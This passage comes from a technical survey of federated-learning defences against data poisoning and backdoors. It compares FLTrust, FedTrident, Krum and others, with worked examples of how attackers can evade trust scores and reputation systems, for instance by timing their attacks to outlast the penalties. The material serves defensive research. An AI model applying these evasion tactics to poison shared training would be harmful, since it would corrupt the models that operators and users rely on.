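| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.5% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.105 |

FLTrust cuts D's contribution from 2.5 to 0.105 but doesn't exclude D. A similarity of 0.2 means D's update is almost at right angles to the trusted one. After rescaling, the update has a component of only 0.2 in the trusted direction and one of 0.98 at right angles to it. The score doesn't show whether that larger component is harmful.

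An attacker can exploit this by combining useful training with a backdoor. Suppose the useful part of the update has length $a$ and points in the trusted direction, while the backdoor part has length $b$ and is at right angles to it. The trust score is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and rescaling changes the backdoor part to $b/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ (taking the trusted update's length as 1). The backdoor's push on the model, before the server divides by the total trust, is the product of the two:

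$$\frac{ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The push is largest when the two parts are equal, where it is 0.5 and the trust score is 0.71. Adding more poison beyond that reduces the push, because the loss of trust outweighs the larger backdoor part. FLTrust therefore limits how hard each device can push a backdoor but doesn't remove it.

### Where the clean data comes from

The trusted update reflects only what is in the root dataset. If the dataset has no examples of wolves, an honest device learning to recognise wolves may send an update that has little similarity to the trusted one and therefore receives less weight. A backdoor may also go unnoticed if the dataset has no examples of its trigger, as with other uses of trusted data. The server therefore needs clean data that is representative of the devices' data, which is usually private.

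*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the server add synthetic records to the real ones it holds. In the paper's tests, the real records equalled 1% of the training data and the synthetic ones another 4%. Each record is a table row describing a person. The generator measures how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns vary together, then draws new rows that match both patterns.

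GuardFed also checks whether a model treats two groups of people equally, because an attacker might try to make it unfair by swapping the recorded race or sex in its data. Let $F$ be the difference between the groups in the share of true positive cases that the model identifies. The trust score is

$$\text{Trust}_k = \max(0, \cos_k)\; e^{-\tau F_k}$$

where $\cos_k$ is the similarity to the server's reference update and $\tau$ sets the penalty for unfairness. With a similarity of 0.8 and $\tau = 5$, for example, the score is 0.65 when the difference is 0.04 and 0.11 when it is 0.4. The server averages the updates that score above a threshold and ignores the rest.

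Li and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, with 20% of devices malicious. Some attackers swapped the recorded race, while others altered their updates to lower accuracy. When data differed between devices, GuardFed was 65.8% accurate with a difference between groups of 0.055, while FLTrust was 63.2% accurate with a difference of 0.217. But the differences were already 0.047 and 0.200 without any attack, so most of GuardFed's fairness advantage does not come from catching attackers.

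The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of synthetic records, because GuardFed differs from FLTrust in other ways. Synthetic records can't fill gaps in the server's data. For COMPAS, 1% of the data is only a few dozen people, and if these include nobody from a small group, the generator has no examples of that group to learn from.

### FLTrust in a fine-tuning test

An organisation that has already trained a model on its own data may have suitable clean data left over. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, October 2026) tested FLTrust in this situation. The researchers first trained a network centrally to recognise ten kinds of simple drawings. Ten simulated devices then trained only its final layer on their own drawings for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 drawings from the first stage as its root dataset.

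The malicious devices planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 20% of their training drawings and labelling those drawings as donuts. The table compares FLTrust with plain federated averaging.

| Malicious devices | Average trust, honest | Average trust, malicious | Attackers' weight, plain / FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain / FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% / 5.1% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
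| 30% | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% / 18.2% | 21.9% / 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% / 26.6% | 31.3% / 4.0% |
| 100% | – | 0.250 | 100% / 100% | 54.7% / 50.2% |

Across these tests and a set of label-flipping tests, honest devices had average scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. Every device had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust excluded none. The malicious devices scored above zero because most of their data was clean and their updates still partly agreed with the server's.

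With 30% malicious devices, the attackers' weight roughly halved, but the backdoor's success fell to about a twelfth. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute part of this to rescaling, which stops a poisoned update from entering the average at full strength. When half the devices were malicious, the backdoor's success was still rising at the end of training, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50. FLTrust therefore slowed the backdoor without stopping it, and the backdoor might have become more successful with longer training. Perifanis and Pavlidis didn't test any share of malicious devices between 50% and 100%, so the results don't show at what share the protection fails.

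In the label-flipping tests, malicious devices labelled circles as donuts. Three malicious devices that held 64% of all circle drawings made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles under plain averaging. Five malicious devices that held only 21% of the drawings had no measurable effect. FLTrust cut the 12.6% error rate to 0.8%. When all ten devices were malicious, the model misclassified 97.8% of circles with either method.

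Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once. The root drawings came from the same source as the test drawings, which favours FLTrust, and the attackers didn't adjust their updates to raise their scores.

### Comparing a device with its own past

FLTrust calculates its scores afresh in every round. FLDetector, a defence from 2022, uses a device's history to predict its next update:

$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

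Here $g_{t-1}$ is the device's previous update, $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the shared model since then, and $H$ is an estimate of how updates respond to such changes. The server flags devices whose updates repeatedly differ from the predictions.

In the one-number dog classifier from the beginning of the report, a device moves $w$ halfway towards the average of its labels, so $H$ is −0.5. If $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an honest device's update should fall from +0.25 to +0.20. A device that starts flipping all its labels in the second round sends −0.30 instead of the predicted +0.20, so it stands out. But a device that has flipped its labels from the start sends −0.25 and then −0.30, which matches the prediction. In this toy case, FLDetector can catch an attacker who changes behaviour but not one who always trains on the same false labels. Liu and Papadimitratos also describe FLDetector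 as fragile when there are many attackers or when honest devices hold very different data.

*KeTS* (2025) also tracks how each device's updates change over time. It places the devices on a scale by this history and looks for separate groups, to try to distinguish attackers from honest devices that merely have unusual data.

### Earning trust before attacking

FedTrident uses past rounds by keeping a running rating of each vehicle. In each round, it identifies the two classes that the attackers seem to be making the model confuse, using the parts of the final layer where updates are large and disagree most in direction. It splits the updates into two clusters and discards the denser one, because attackers with the same goal tend to send similar updates. It then adjusts each vehicle's rating.

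Ratings start at 0.80 and can't exceed 1.00. A vehicle gains 0.05 each time it takes part without being flagged. The first flag lowers its rating by 0.15, a second in a row by another 0.30, a third by another 0.45, and so on. The server excludes the vehicle when its rating reaches zero.

Suppose an attacker takes part honestly four times, then attacks every time after that, and the detector flags every attack. The table compares FedTrident's ratings with those of a simpler system in which each reward and each penalty is 0.05.

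| Times taken part | Latest conduct | Equal steps | FedTrident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Honest | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Attack | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Attack | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 7 | Attack | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Attack | 0.80 | 0, excluded |

With equal steps, the attacker's score is back where it started after four attacks, and it could make 16 more before exclusion. With FedTrident's steps, the honest rounds allow it only one extra attack, since its score reaches zero after four attacks instead of three.

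The penalty grows only with consecutive flags, so an attacker can last longer by not attacking twice in a row. If it starts with a score of 1.00 and attacks every other time it takes part, it loses 0.15 with each attack and regains 0.05 in between. Its score reaches zero on its tenth attack, the 19th time it takes part. In Liu and Papadimitratos's experiments, 20 of the 100 vehicles took part in each of 60 rounds, so each vehicle took part 12 times on average. Most attackers using this pattern would therefore have stayed in until the end. An attacker that attacks one time in four regains everything it loses and can continue indefinitely.

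FedTrident discards flagged updates, so these attacks would do little harm if the detector caught them all. An attack that it misses enters the model and also raises the attacker's rating by 0.05. When the server excludes a vehicle, it subtracts that vehicle's past accepted updates from the model. This repair is only approximate, because the other vehicles trained on the poisoned model in the meantime.

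Honest vehicles' ratings can fall too. The clustering step always produces two groups, so the server may keep flagging honest vehicles even after it has excluded every attacker. An honest vehicle flagged at random a quarter of the time would gradually move towards exclusion.

In the tests on water-covered roads, FedTrident raised the share of correct classifications to 74.7%, close to the 78.0% without an attack. DEFEND, an earlier defence from the same researchers with fixed rating steps, reached 59.5%. But DEFEND also has a simpler detector, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from FedTrident's unequal steps.

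### Measuring whether an update helps

A server with clean test data can add each update to the current model and measure how accuracy changes. Rejecting every update that lowers accuracy would exclude many honest devices, since a device with only a few classes may make the model worse on the others. In October 2026, Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, proposed comparing each device's effect on accuracy with the effects of the other updates in the same round:

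$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the change in accuracy from device $i$'s update, and $m$ is the median change. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the changes from $m$. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation.

Suppose five updates change accuracy by +1, +0.5, 0, −0.5 and −12 percentage points. The median is 0 and the MAD is 0.5, so the last update has a $z$ of about −16. The server rejects updates with a $z$ below −3.5, so in this round it rejects any that lower accuracy by more than about 2.6 points. An honest update that lowered accuracy by 2 points would pass.

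An update must also pass a test of its direction and size:

$$D_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{2}\; e^{-\max(0,\; r_i - 1.5)} \ge 0.55$$

where $c_i$ is its cosine similarity to the median of all the updates (taken separately for each parameter) and $r_i$ is its length divided by the median length. An update of ordinary length needs a similarity of only 0.1 to pass. One that is twice as long as the median needs 0.81, and one more than about 2.1 times as long can't pass at all.

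The server weights each accepted update by the device's trust score. The current update's effect on accuracy makes up 40% of the basic score, and its direction and size make up 30%. Another 20% depends mainly on the device's record in earlier rounds, and the remaining 10% depends on how often the server has recently selected it. Because the current update determines 70% of the basic score, an attacker with a good record loses much of its trust as soon as it sends an update that fails the tests.

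### Lowering an attacker's influence without identifying it

Shrestha and Joshi tested their method on handwritten digits divided among 50 devices. Ten of the devices were malicious and changed every label to the next digit in every round. The server selected ten devices at random for each of 100 rounds and tested their updates on 1,000 clean images. The table shows averages over five runs for moderately uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$) and very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$).

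| Method | Data | Final accuracy | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Moderately uneven | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust weights only | Moderately uneven | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust weights and screening | Moderately uneven | 98.4% | 4.2% | 90.3% |
| Plain averaging | Very uneven | 79.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust weights only | Very uneven | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
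| Trust weights and screening | Very uneven | 95.3% | 11.5% | 76.9% |

Plain averaging did better on the more uneven data only because its results varied widely between runs. Trust weights alone protected the model, even though the server accepted every malicious update. Screening kept most of those updates out but made the model no more accurate, and on very uneven data it lowered accuracy by about a percentage point because the server also rejected many honest updates.

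Since a fifth of the devices were malicious, about 71% of the rejected updates came from attackers when data was moderately uneven. When data was very uneven, about 49% did, so a rejected update was slightly more likely to be honest than malicious. Shrestha and Joshi don't report which honest devices the server rejected, but they note that devices with few examples or an unusual mix of digits may have fared worse.

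The trust scores at the end of training identified attackers better than the screening in individual rounds. On moderately uneven data, honest devices finished with scores around 0.48 and attackers around 0.03, with no overlap. On very uneven data, the separation was nearly complete. But these attackers flipped all their labels every time they took part, so evidence against them built up quickly. An operator facing more cautious attackers would also have to choose a cut-off score without knowing which devices were malicious.

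The comparison with other updates can fail when a round contains too many attackers. If ten of the 50 devices are malicious, at least half of the ten selected will be malicious in about two rounds out of 100. In those rounds, the median may not represent honest behaviour. Using clean test images doesn't prevent this, because the server compares each update's effect on accuracy with the effects of the other updates.

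If an operator only wants an accurate model, lowering the attackers' weight may be enough. If the operator pays for every accepted update, it also needs to identify attackers, because trust weights alone would mean paying all of them in full. With screening, on the most uneven data, the operator would still pay for 11.5% of malicious updates and refuse to pay for 23.1% of honest ones.

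## What happens when honest devices hold different data?

When Shrestha and Joshi divided handwritten digits very unevenly among devices, about half of the updates their server rejected came from honest devices. Better thresholds can reduce these mistakes but can't eliminate them, because an honest device with rare data and a poisoned device can send identical updates.

### Two explanations for the same updates

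Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter $w$, the estimated probability that a certain shadow on a scan means disease. As in the earlier dog classifier, $w$ starts at 0.5 and each hospital moves it halfway towards the average of its own labels. The shadow always means disease in adults and is always harmless in children, but the model isn't given the patient's age. Someone has flipped the labels at one hospital. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

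| | Hospitals 1–8 | Hospital 9 | Hospital 10 | Average honest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Adults, correct labels | Adults, correct labels | Adults, flipped labels | 1 |
| Case B | Adults, correct labels | Children, flipped labels | Children, correct labels | 0.89 |
| Update sent in both cases | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | |

The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, in this round and every later one, so a longer history doesn't help. If it excludes the tenth hospital, $w$ ends up at 1, which is correct in case A. In case B, excluding that hospital removes the only correct labels for children and keeps the false ones.

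The server could instead tolerate more variation. The tenth hospital's update is 0.5 from the median, so a tolerance of 0.5 would let it in, but the same tolerance would also let in the poisoned hospital in case A. Attackers can also exploit a wide tolerance by copying the most harmful honest predictions, as they did in Roux and colleagues' tests.

A model given the patient's age could learn both rules, but the children's hospital would still send unusual updates and might still be excluded.

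### What exclusion costs when nobody attacks

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares plain averaging with four defences. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each number in the updates. FABA removes the updates farthest from the average. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point. LFighter sorts the updates into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

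They divided handwritten digits among ten devices. One device flipped a chosen share of its labels, changing each of these labels from $b$ to $9-b$. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network when this device flipped none or all of its labels. The number after each description is the Dirichlet concentration parameter.

| Data | Labels flipped | Plain averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
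|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even (5) | None | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Nearly even (5) | All | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Uneven (0.1) | None | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Uneven (0.1) | All | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| Very uneven (0.03) | None | 94.3% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Very uneven (0.03) | All | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
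| Extremely uneven (0.01) | None | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Extremely uneven (0.01) | All | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

On the most uneven data, trimmed mean lowered accuracy by more than 14 percentage points even though every device was honest. On very uneven data, LFighter did better with an attacker present (94.0%) than without one (85.2%), probably because it always discards a cluster of updates, even when all of them are honest.

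On very uneven data, averaging performed best when the tenth device flipped 80% of its labels or fewer. When the device flipped all its labels, LFighter beat averaging by 11 points on both uneven and very uneven data. To choose a method, an operator would therefore have to guess both how uneven the data is and how strong the attack will be.

On the most uneven data, a full attack also reduced the accuracy of averaging by 9.5 points, about what a model would lose if it couldn't recognise one of the ten digits. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. If the poisoned device holds nearly all the examples of a digit, few correct labels for that digit remain, and no combining rule can recover the missing ones.

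### Why averaging can withstand false labels

Peng and colleagues also prove limits on the harm that false labels can do. Let $\delta$ be the share of devices that are poisoned. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest device's update and the honest average, and $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned device's update and that average. After long training, the remaining error is at most of the order of

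$$\delta^2A^2 \ \text{ with plain averaging,} \qquad \rho^2\xi^2 \ \text{ with a robust rule.}$$

The error here is the average squared size of the update that the honest data would still produce, which is zero once training has settled on that data. The constant $\rho$ measures how far a robust rule's result can be from the honest average, as a multiple of $\xi$. $\rho$ can't be arbitrarily small, because the rule's input doesn't identify which devices are honest.

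The robust rule has the better guarantee when honest devices hold similar data, because $\xi$ is then small. When their data differs greatly, $\xi$ grows to about the size of $A$. The table compares the guarantees in that case, ignoring constant factors. The last two columns are relative to plain averaging.

| Rule | Limit on the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
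| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |

These are worst-case limits, so a rule with a higher limit may still do better on a particular dataset. But Peng and colleagues use two cases that the server cannot tell apart, as in the hospital example, to prove that no method that treats all devices alike can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. On very uneven data, plain averaging therefore has the best possible guarantee among these methods, apart from constant factors.

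The result depends on the poisoned devices following the training procedure exactly. They may change any of their labels, but they keep their real inputs and send the updates the software computes, which limits $A$. In the simplest model that Peng and colleagues study, one example's influence on the model can't exceed twice the length of its input vector, whatever its label. An attacker who sends arbitrary updates has no such limit, so a single attacker could ruin federated averaging in Chang and colleagues' tests.

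The experiments also measure only overall accuracy, which can hide a narrow attack, as it did in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments.

### Networks without a server

In a peer-to-peer network, attackers who are rare overall may make up a large share of one device's neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis to this setting in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They compared robust rules with a weighted average in which the weights each device gives and the weights it receives both sum to one, so every device has the same overall influence.

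If honest data differs greatly, the weighted average's error is of the order of $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is again the poisoned share of the whole network. For the best robust rule of a common type (one that returns the honest neighbours' value whenever they agree and are in the majority), the error is of the order of $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest poisoned share in any honest device's neighbourhood, counting the device itself. In one test network, one device in ten was poisoned, but the poisoned share reached a third in some neighbourhoods. Ignoring constants, the robust rule's error would then be about 11 times the weighted average's.

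Robust rules can also cut the network in two. If ten devices form a line and one in the middle is poisoned, the honest devices on either side can reach each other only through it. A rule that ignores the poisoned device also blocks what it passes on from the other side. Averaging keeps the connection open but also lets in some poison.

Peng and colleagues tested these networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100. When each device held different classes, the weighted average was the most accurate rule on the line network and on the network where the attacker made up a third of some neighbourhoods. It was among the best on a better-connected network. When the devices held similar data, the weighted average lost this advantage, and robust rules sometimes beat it. As in the earlier paper, the poisoned devices changed only their labels and passed on their models as the procedure required.

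### When an attacker can invent its data

Attackers become much more powerful if they can also make up inputs and supply as many examples as they like. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, such an attacker can do as much harm as one who sends arbitrary updates.

In their setting, each device $n$ trains a personal model $\theta_n$ on its data $D_n$, and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$ (a different use of the symbol from the one above). Training minimises

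$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

The first sum measures how badly each personal model fits its own data, and the second draws the personal models and the shared model together. The proof turns an attack with arbitrary updates into a dataset:

1. Suppose the attacker can move the shared model to a chosen target by sending updates that eventually settle on a fixed value.
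2. Some personal model would exert the same pull on the shared model.
3. The attacker labels enough data with that personal model. When its device trains on this data as the software prescribes, it arrives at the same model and exerts the same pull.

Step 3 works only if any device with enough consistent data ends up with the model that its data describes, whatever the other devices send. Honest users want this property too, because it ensures they can get a model that suits them. The theorem also requires a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck.

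This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' result. Their devices all have the same number of examples and average over them, so false labels can have only limited influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the loss over all of a device's examples, so a device with more data has more influence.

In one attack, the attacker uses the last change in the shared model to work out the total of what everyone else sent, then sends whatever would cancel that and move the model to its target. The attack needs only the shared models and the learning rate, so secure aggregation wouldn't stop it. In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and a single attacker made the shared model read every digit as the next one. The attacker could do the same by training honestly on only 2,000 poisoned images. The method generates these images from random ones, so a person who saw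 them would probably notice something wrong, but in federated learning nobody sees them.

The theorem doesn't cover training a whole deep network, because different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. It can apply to the final layer if the earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs that produce any internal representation it needs.

### Limits on what any method can guarantee

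Through this equivalence, known limits on defending against arbitrary updates also apply to poisoned data. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no method can guarantee that the shared model stays closer to the honest average than

$$\frac{F}{N-F} \times \text{the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models}$$

and no guarantee of this kind is possible at all once half the users are malicious. With 20 malicious users out of 100, the factor is 0.25, and with 40 it is 0.67.

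The hospital example shows where the limit comes from. In case A, the honest hospitals agree completely, so the guarantee requires $w$ to be 1. The server must then give the same answer in case B, where that answer is wrong by 0.11, or $1/(10-1)$ of the difference between the adult and children's hospitals.

The earlier *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) is more encouraging. It proves that reliable learning from several sources is possible as long as attackers manipulate fewer than half of them. It also proves that applying a robust training method to the pooled data isn't enough, so the learner has to track which source supplied which data. But Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that work of this kind assumes all honest contributors would label an input the same way. In content moderation, for instance, honest people disagree about which words are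 abusive. A contributor accused of poisoning can claim that its labels reflect a sincere minority view, and nobody can disprove this from the labels alone.

### Poisoning with genuine examples

An attacker may not need false labels at all. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, consider any bad outcome that has some chance of happening without an attack, such as a model that misclassifies one person's scan. If that chance is $\mu$ and the attacker controls $k$ of $m$ contributors, they prove that an attack exists that raises it to about

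$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}$$

Here $p$ is roughly the share of its contributors' data that the attacker may alter. Suppose a bad outcome has a 5% chance and the attacker controls a fifth of the contributors. The chance rises to $0.05^{0.8}$, or 9.1%, if the attacker can alter all of their data, and to 6.7% if it can alter only half.

Whenever a corrupted contributor is due to send an example, the attacker draws one from that contributor's real distribution and simulates the rest of training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker sends the example. Otherwise it draws another and tries again. An honest contributor could have sent any of these examples with the same label. The attacker affects only which examples are sent, so its data can look like that of an honest device with unusual experiences.

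The theorem applies to any training method, including one with built-in defences, though a defence can still help by lowering $\mu$. If the outcome could never happen without an attack, the formula gives zero. When the outcome has a 5% chance, the attacker needs about 20 simulated training runs to choose one example, which would be impractical for a large model. The attacker must also be able to draw realistic samples from the other contributors' distributions.

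### Comparing devices only with similar ones

One remedy is to group similar devices and look for outliers within each group. A children's hospital would then be compared with other children's hospitals and would no longer stand out.

However, smaller groups are easier to take over. Suppose 900 of 1,000 devices hold common data, 40 hold rare data and 60 are malicious. The attackers make up 6% of all devices, but if they imitate the devices with rare data, they make up 60% of that group, and the 40 honest devices look like the outliers.

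Attackers can also pass for an honest minority if they all follow the same false rule in every round and target cases for which the defender has no trusted answers. FoolsGold would flag their similarity, but honest devices with the same kind of rare data also resemble one another.

A server that discards a suspicious group risks the same losses LFighter had when no labels were flipped. In Peng and colleagues' 2026 tests, LFighter also lost much of its accuracy when each device held different classes and the devices were arranged in a line with the attacker between the honest ones.

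The server could instead train a separate model for each group. Attackers grouped by themselves would then harm only their own model, but those who joined the rare-data group could still control its model. The 40 honest devices would also lose the benefit of the other 900 devices' training.

### Giving each device its own model

Personal models don't require the server to decide which group a device belongs to. Each device keeps a model that fits its own data and uses the shared model to fill the gaps. Suppose a children's hospital has $n$ scans that all call for $w = 0$, while the shared model is at 0.9. If every scan adds the squared distance from its label to the loss and $\lambda$ is 100, the hospital's personal model settles at

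$$w = \frac{n \times 0 + 100 \times 0.9}{n + 100}$$

With 1,000 scans, this is 0.08, so the hospital's model correctly treats the shadow as harmless. With ten scans, it is 0.82, and the model wrongly reports disease. Personal models therefore protect devices with plenty of data. Devices with little data gain the most from sharing, but they still depend on a model that attackers can influence.

Because Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula squares the distance between each personal model and the shared model, a single user can also move the shared model any distance. For example, if the shared model is the average of all the personal models and ten honest ones stay at 1, an attacker can bring the shared model down to 0 by training its own model to −10. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest using the ordinary distance instead, so that a device's pull stops growing as its model moves away. In their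 test on digits, this change stopped the attack that had worked against the squared distance.

This protection again disadvantages minorities. When each model is a single number, using the ordinary distance makes the shared model the median of the personal models. If nine hospitals have a personal model of 1 and one has 0, the median is 1, while the average would be 0.9. The lone hospital has no influence on the shared model, although it can still keep its personal one.

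### Using trusted reference data

The two hospital cases look identical to the server because it has no correct labels of its own. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a small trusted dataset to decide how much weight each source should get. They measure a source's discrepancy, the largest difference between a model's error rate on the source's data and its error rate on the trusted data, over all the models the learner might choose. The learner then picks weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one and minimise

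$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $d_i$ is the discrepancy of source $i$ and $m_i$ its number of examples. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. The method doesn't require a majority of the sources to be honest.

Its results depend on what the trusted data contains. Suppose the model now receives the patient's age as an input, so it can learn separate rules for adults and children. The table gives three hospitals' discrepancies for two trusted datasets.

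| Hospital | Trusted data: adults only | Trusted data: half adults, half children |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, correct labels | 0 | 0.5 |
| Children, correct labels | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adults, flipped labels | 1 | 1 |

With data from adults only, the children's hospital looks as bad as the poisoned one. If each hospital has 100 scans and $\lambda$ is 5, the hospital with correctly labelled adults gets all the weight. With the mixed data, the two honest hospitals each get half the weight and the poisoned one gets none.

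Konstantinov and Lampert report that their method beat both training on all the data and training on the trusted data alone, for every kind and amount of corruption they tried. A source can calculate its own discrepancy without revealing its data, but a malicious source could lie about the result, so they suggest running the calculation on trusted hardware if necessary.

The same caution applies to FLTrust's success against the backdoor in Perifanis and Pavlidis's 2026 tests, where the trusted drawings closely matched the test drawings. To protect minorities this way, an operator needs correctly labelled examples from each of them, which may be hard to get because the operator may not know which minorities exist.

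## Which methods detect best, and how far can the comparisons be trusted?

In most experiments so far, the researchers who designed a defence also chose the attacks, the data and the settings. Ranking defences requires testing several under the same conditions. Few studies have done this, and their rankings change with the attack, the dataset and how evenly the data is spread across devices.

### Seventeen defences in one benchmark

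Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They divided the data either evenly or unevenly, and had devices send updates either after a single training step or after longer training. This gave 2,040 combinations.

Eight of the attacks used model poisoning to lower overall accuracy. The other seven poisoned data, mostly to plant backdoors, and some also tampered with training. The table gives average results for plain averaging and eight of the defences.

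| Method | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate under data poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
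| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |

Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates farthest out along it. FLAME discards updates that point in unusual directions, shortens long ones and adds noise.

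FLTrust came first in three of the four columns but eighth against data poisoning on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum came first in that column but did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning on MNIST. FLTrust had an advantage because its server held clean data with the same distribution as the devices' data.

These figures measure how much harm attacks caused despite each defence. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many attackers each method identified or how many honest devices it rejected, so their comparison, the largest, doesn't show which method detects best. It also leaves out peer labelling, validators and voting between separately trained models.

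### Changing the conditions changes the ranking

Most of the defences were much less accurate on uneven data. When devices held similar digits and sent an update after each training step, FLTrust, DnC, FLAME and the median all kept accuracy between 92% and 95% under model poisoning. On uneven data, FLTrust still reached 88.3%, but the other three fell to between 52% and 66%, compared with 47.0% for plain averaging.

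The training procedure mattered too. On the uneven digit data, FoolsGold was the second-best defence against model poisoning when devices sent an update after every step, with an accuracy of 81.1%. When devices trained for longer between updates, its accuracy fell to 41.5%, below the 56.5% for plain averaging. It didn't run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit the new data.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50 contributors on MNIST. Under model poisoning, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% and FLAME's by about 20% as attackers increased, while FLTrust and DnC lost only about 1%. Under data poisoning, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated most and FLAME deteriorated least. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of contributors. With 50 contributors, it covers at most 23 attackers, so it did not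 apply to the test with 24.

Krum can also fail when there are far fewer attackers than that limit allows. Tian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it with 20 devices, where the guarantee allows up to eight attackers. The attackers changed every label in their data to a random wrong one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | No attackers, even data | 4 attackers, even data | 8 attackers, even data | 8 attackers, uneven data |
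|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.5% | 62.9% | 46.2% | 46.1% |
| Krum | 61.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Median | 68.3% | 60.5% | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.7% | 62.5% | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| DSPO, scores | 71.2% | 57.3% | 1.4% | 16.2% |
| DSPO, votes | 70.9% | 68.2% | 60.3% | 53.5% |

The 1.8% accuracy with Krum is below the 10% that guessing would give, which suggests that Krum kept choosing poisoned updates, since a model trained only on false labels learns to avoid the right answer. Krum was the second-best defence against data poisoning on the same photographs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but most of the attacks there were backdoors, and each attacker poisoned only about a third of its data. Krum's guarantee also assumes that devices send gradients from a single step, while Tian and colleagues had them train for two passes over their data before sending a model.

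DSPO is Tian and colleagues' own method. It takes the median of each number across the updates, subtracts these medians from every update, and measures the cosine similarity between each pair of results. One version adds up each update's similarities and gives it a weight proportional to the exponential of the total. In the other, each update counts as a vote for or against every other one, and the server builds up confidence in each device over many rounds.

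Exponential weighting may explain why the first version collapsed. An update whose total is 3 higher gets about 20 times the weight, so a few attackers who resemble each other could dominate the average. Voting limits how much any one pair can contribute. The voting version did best with eight attackers, but Tian and colleagues tested it only against label flipping.

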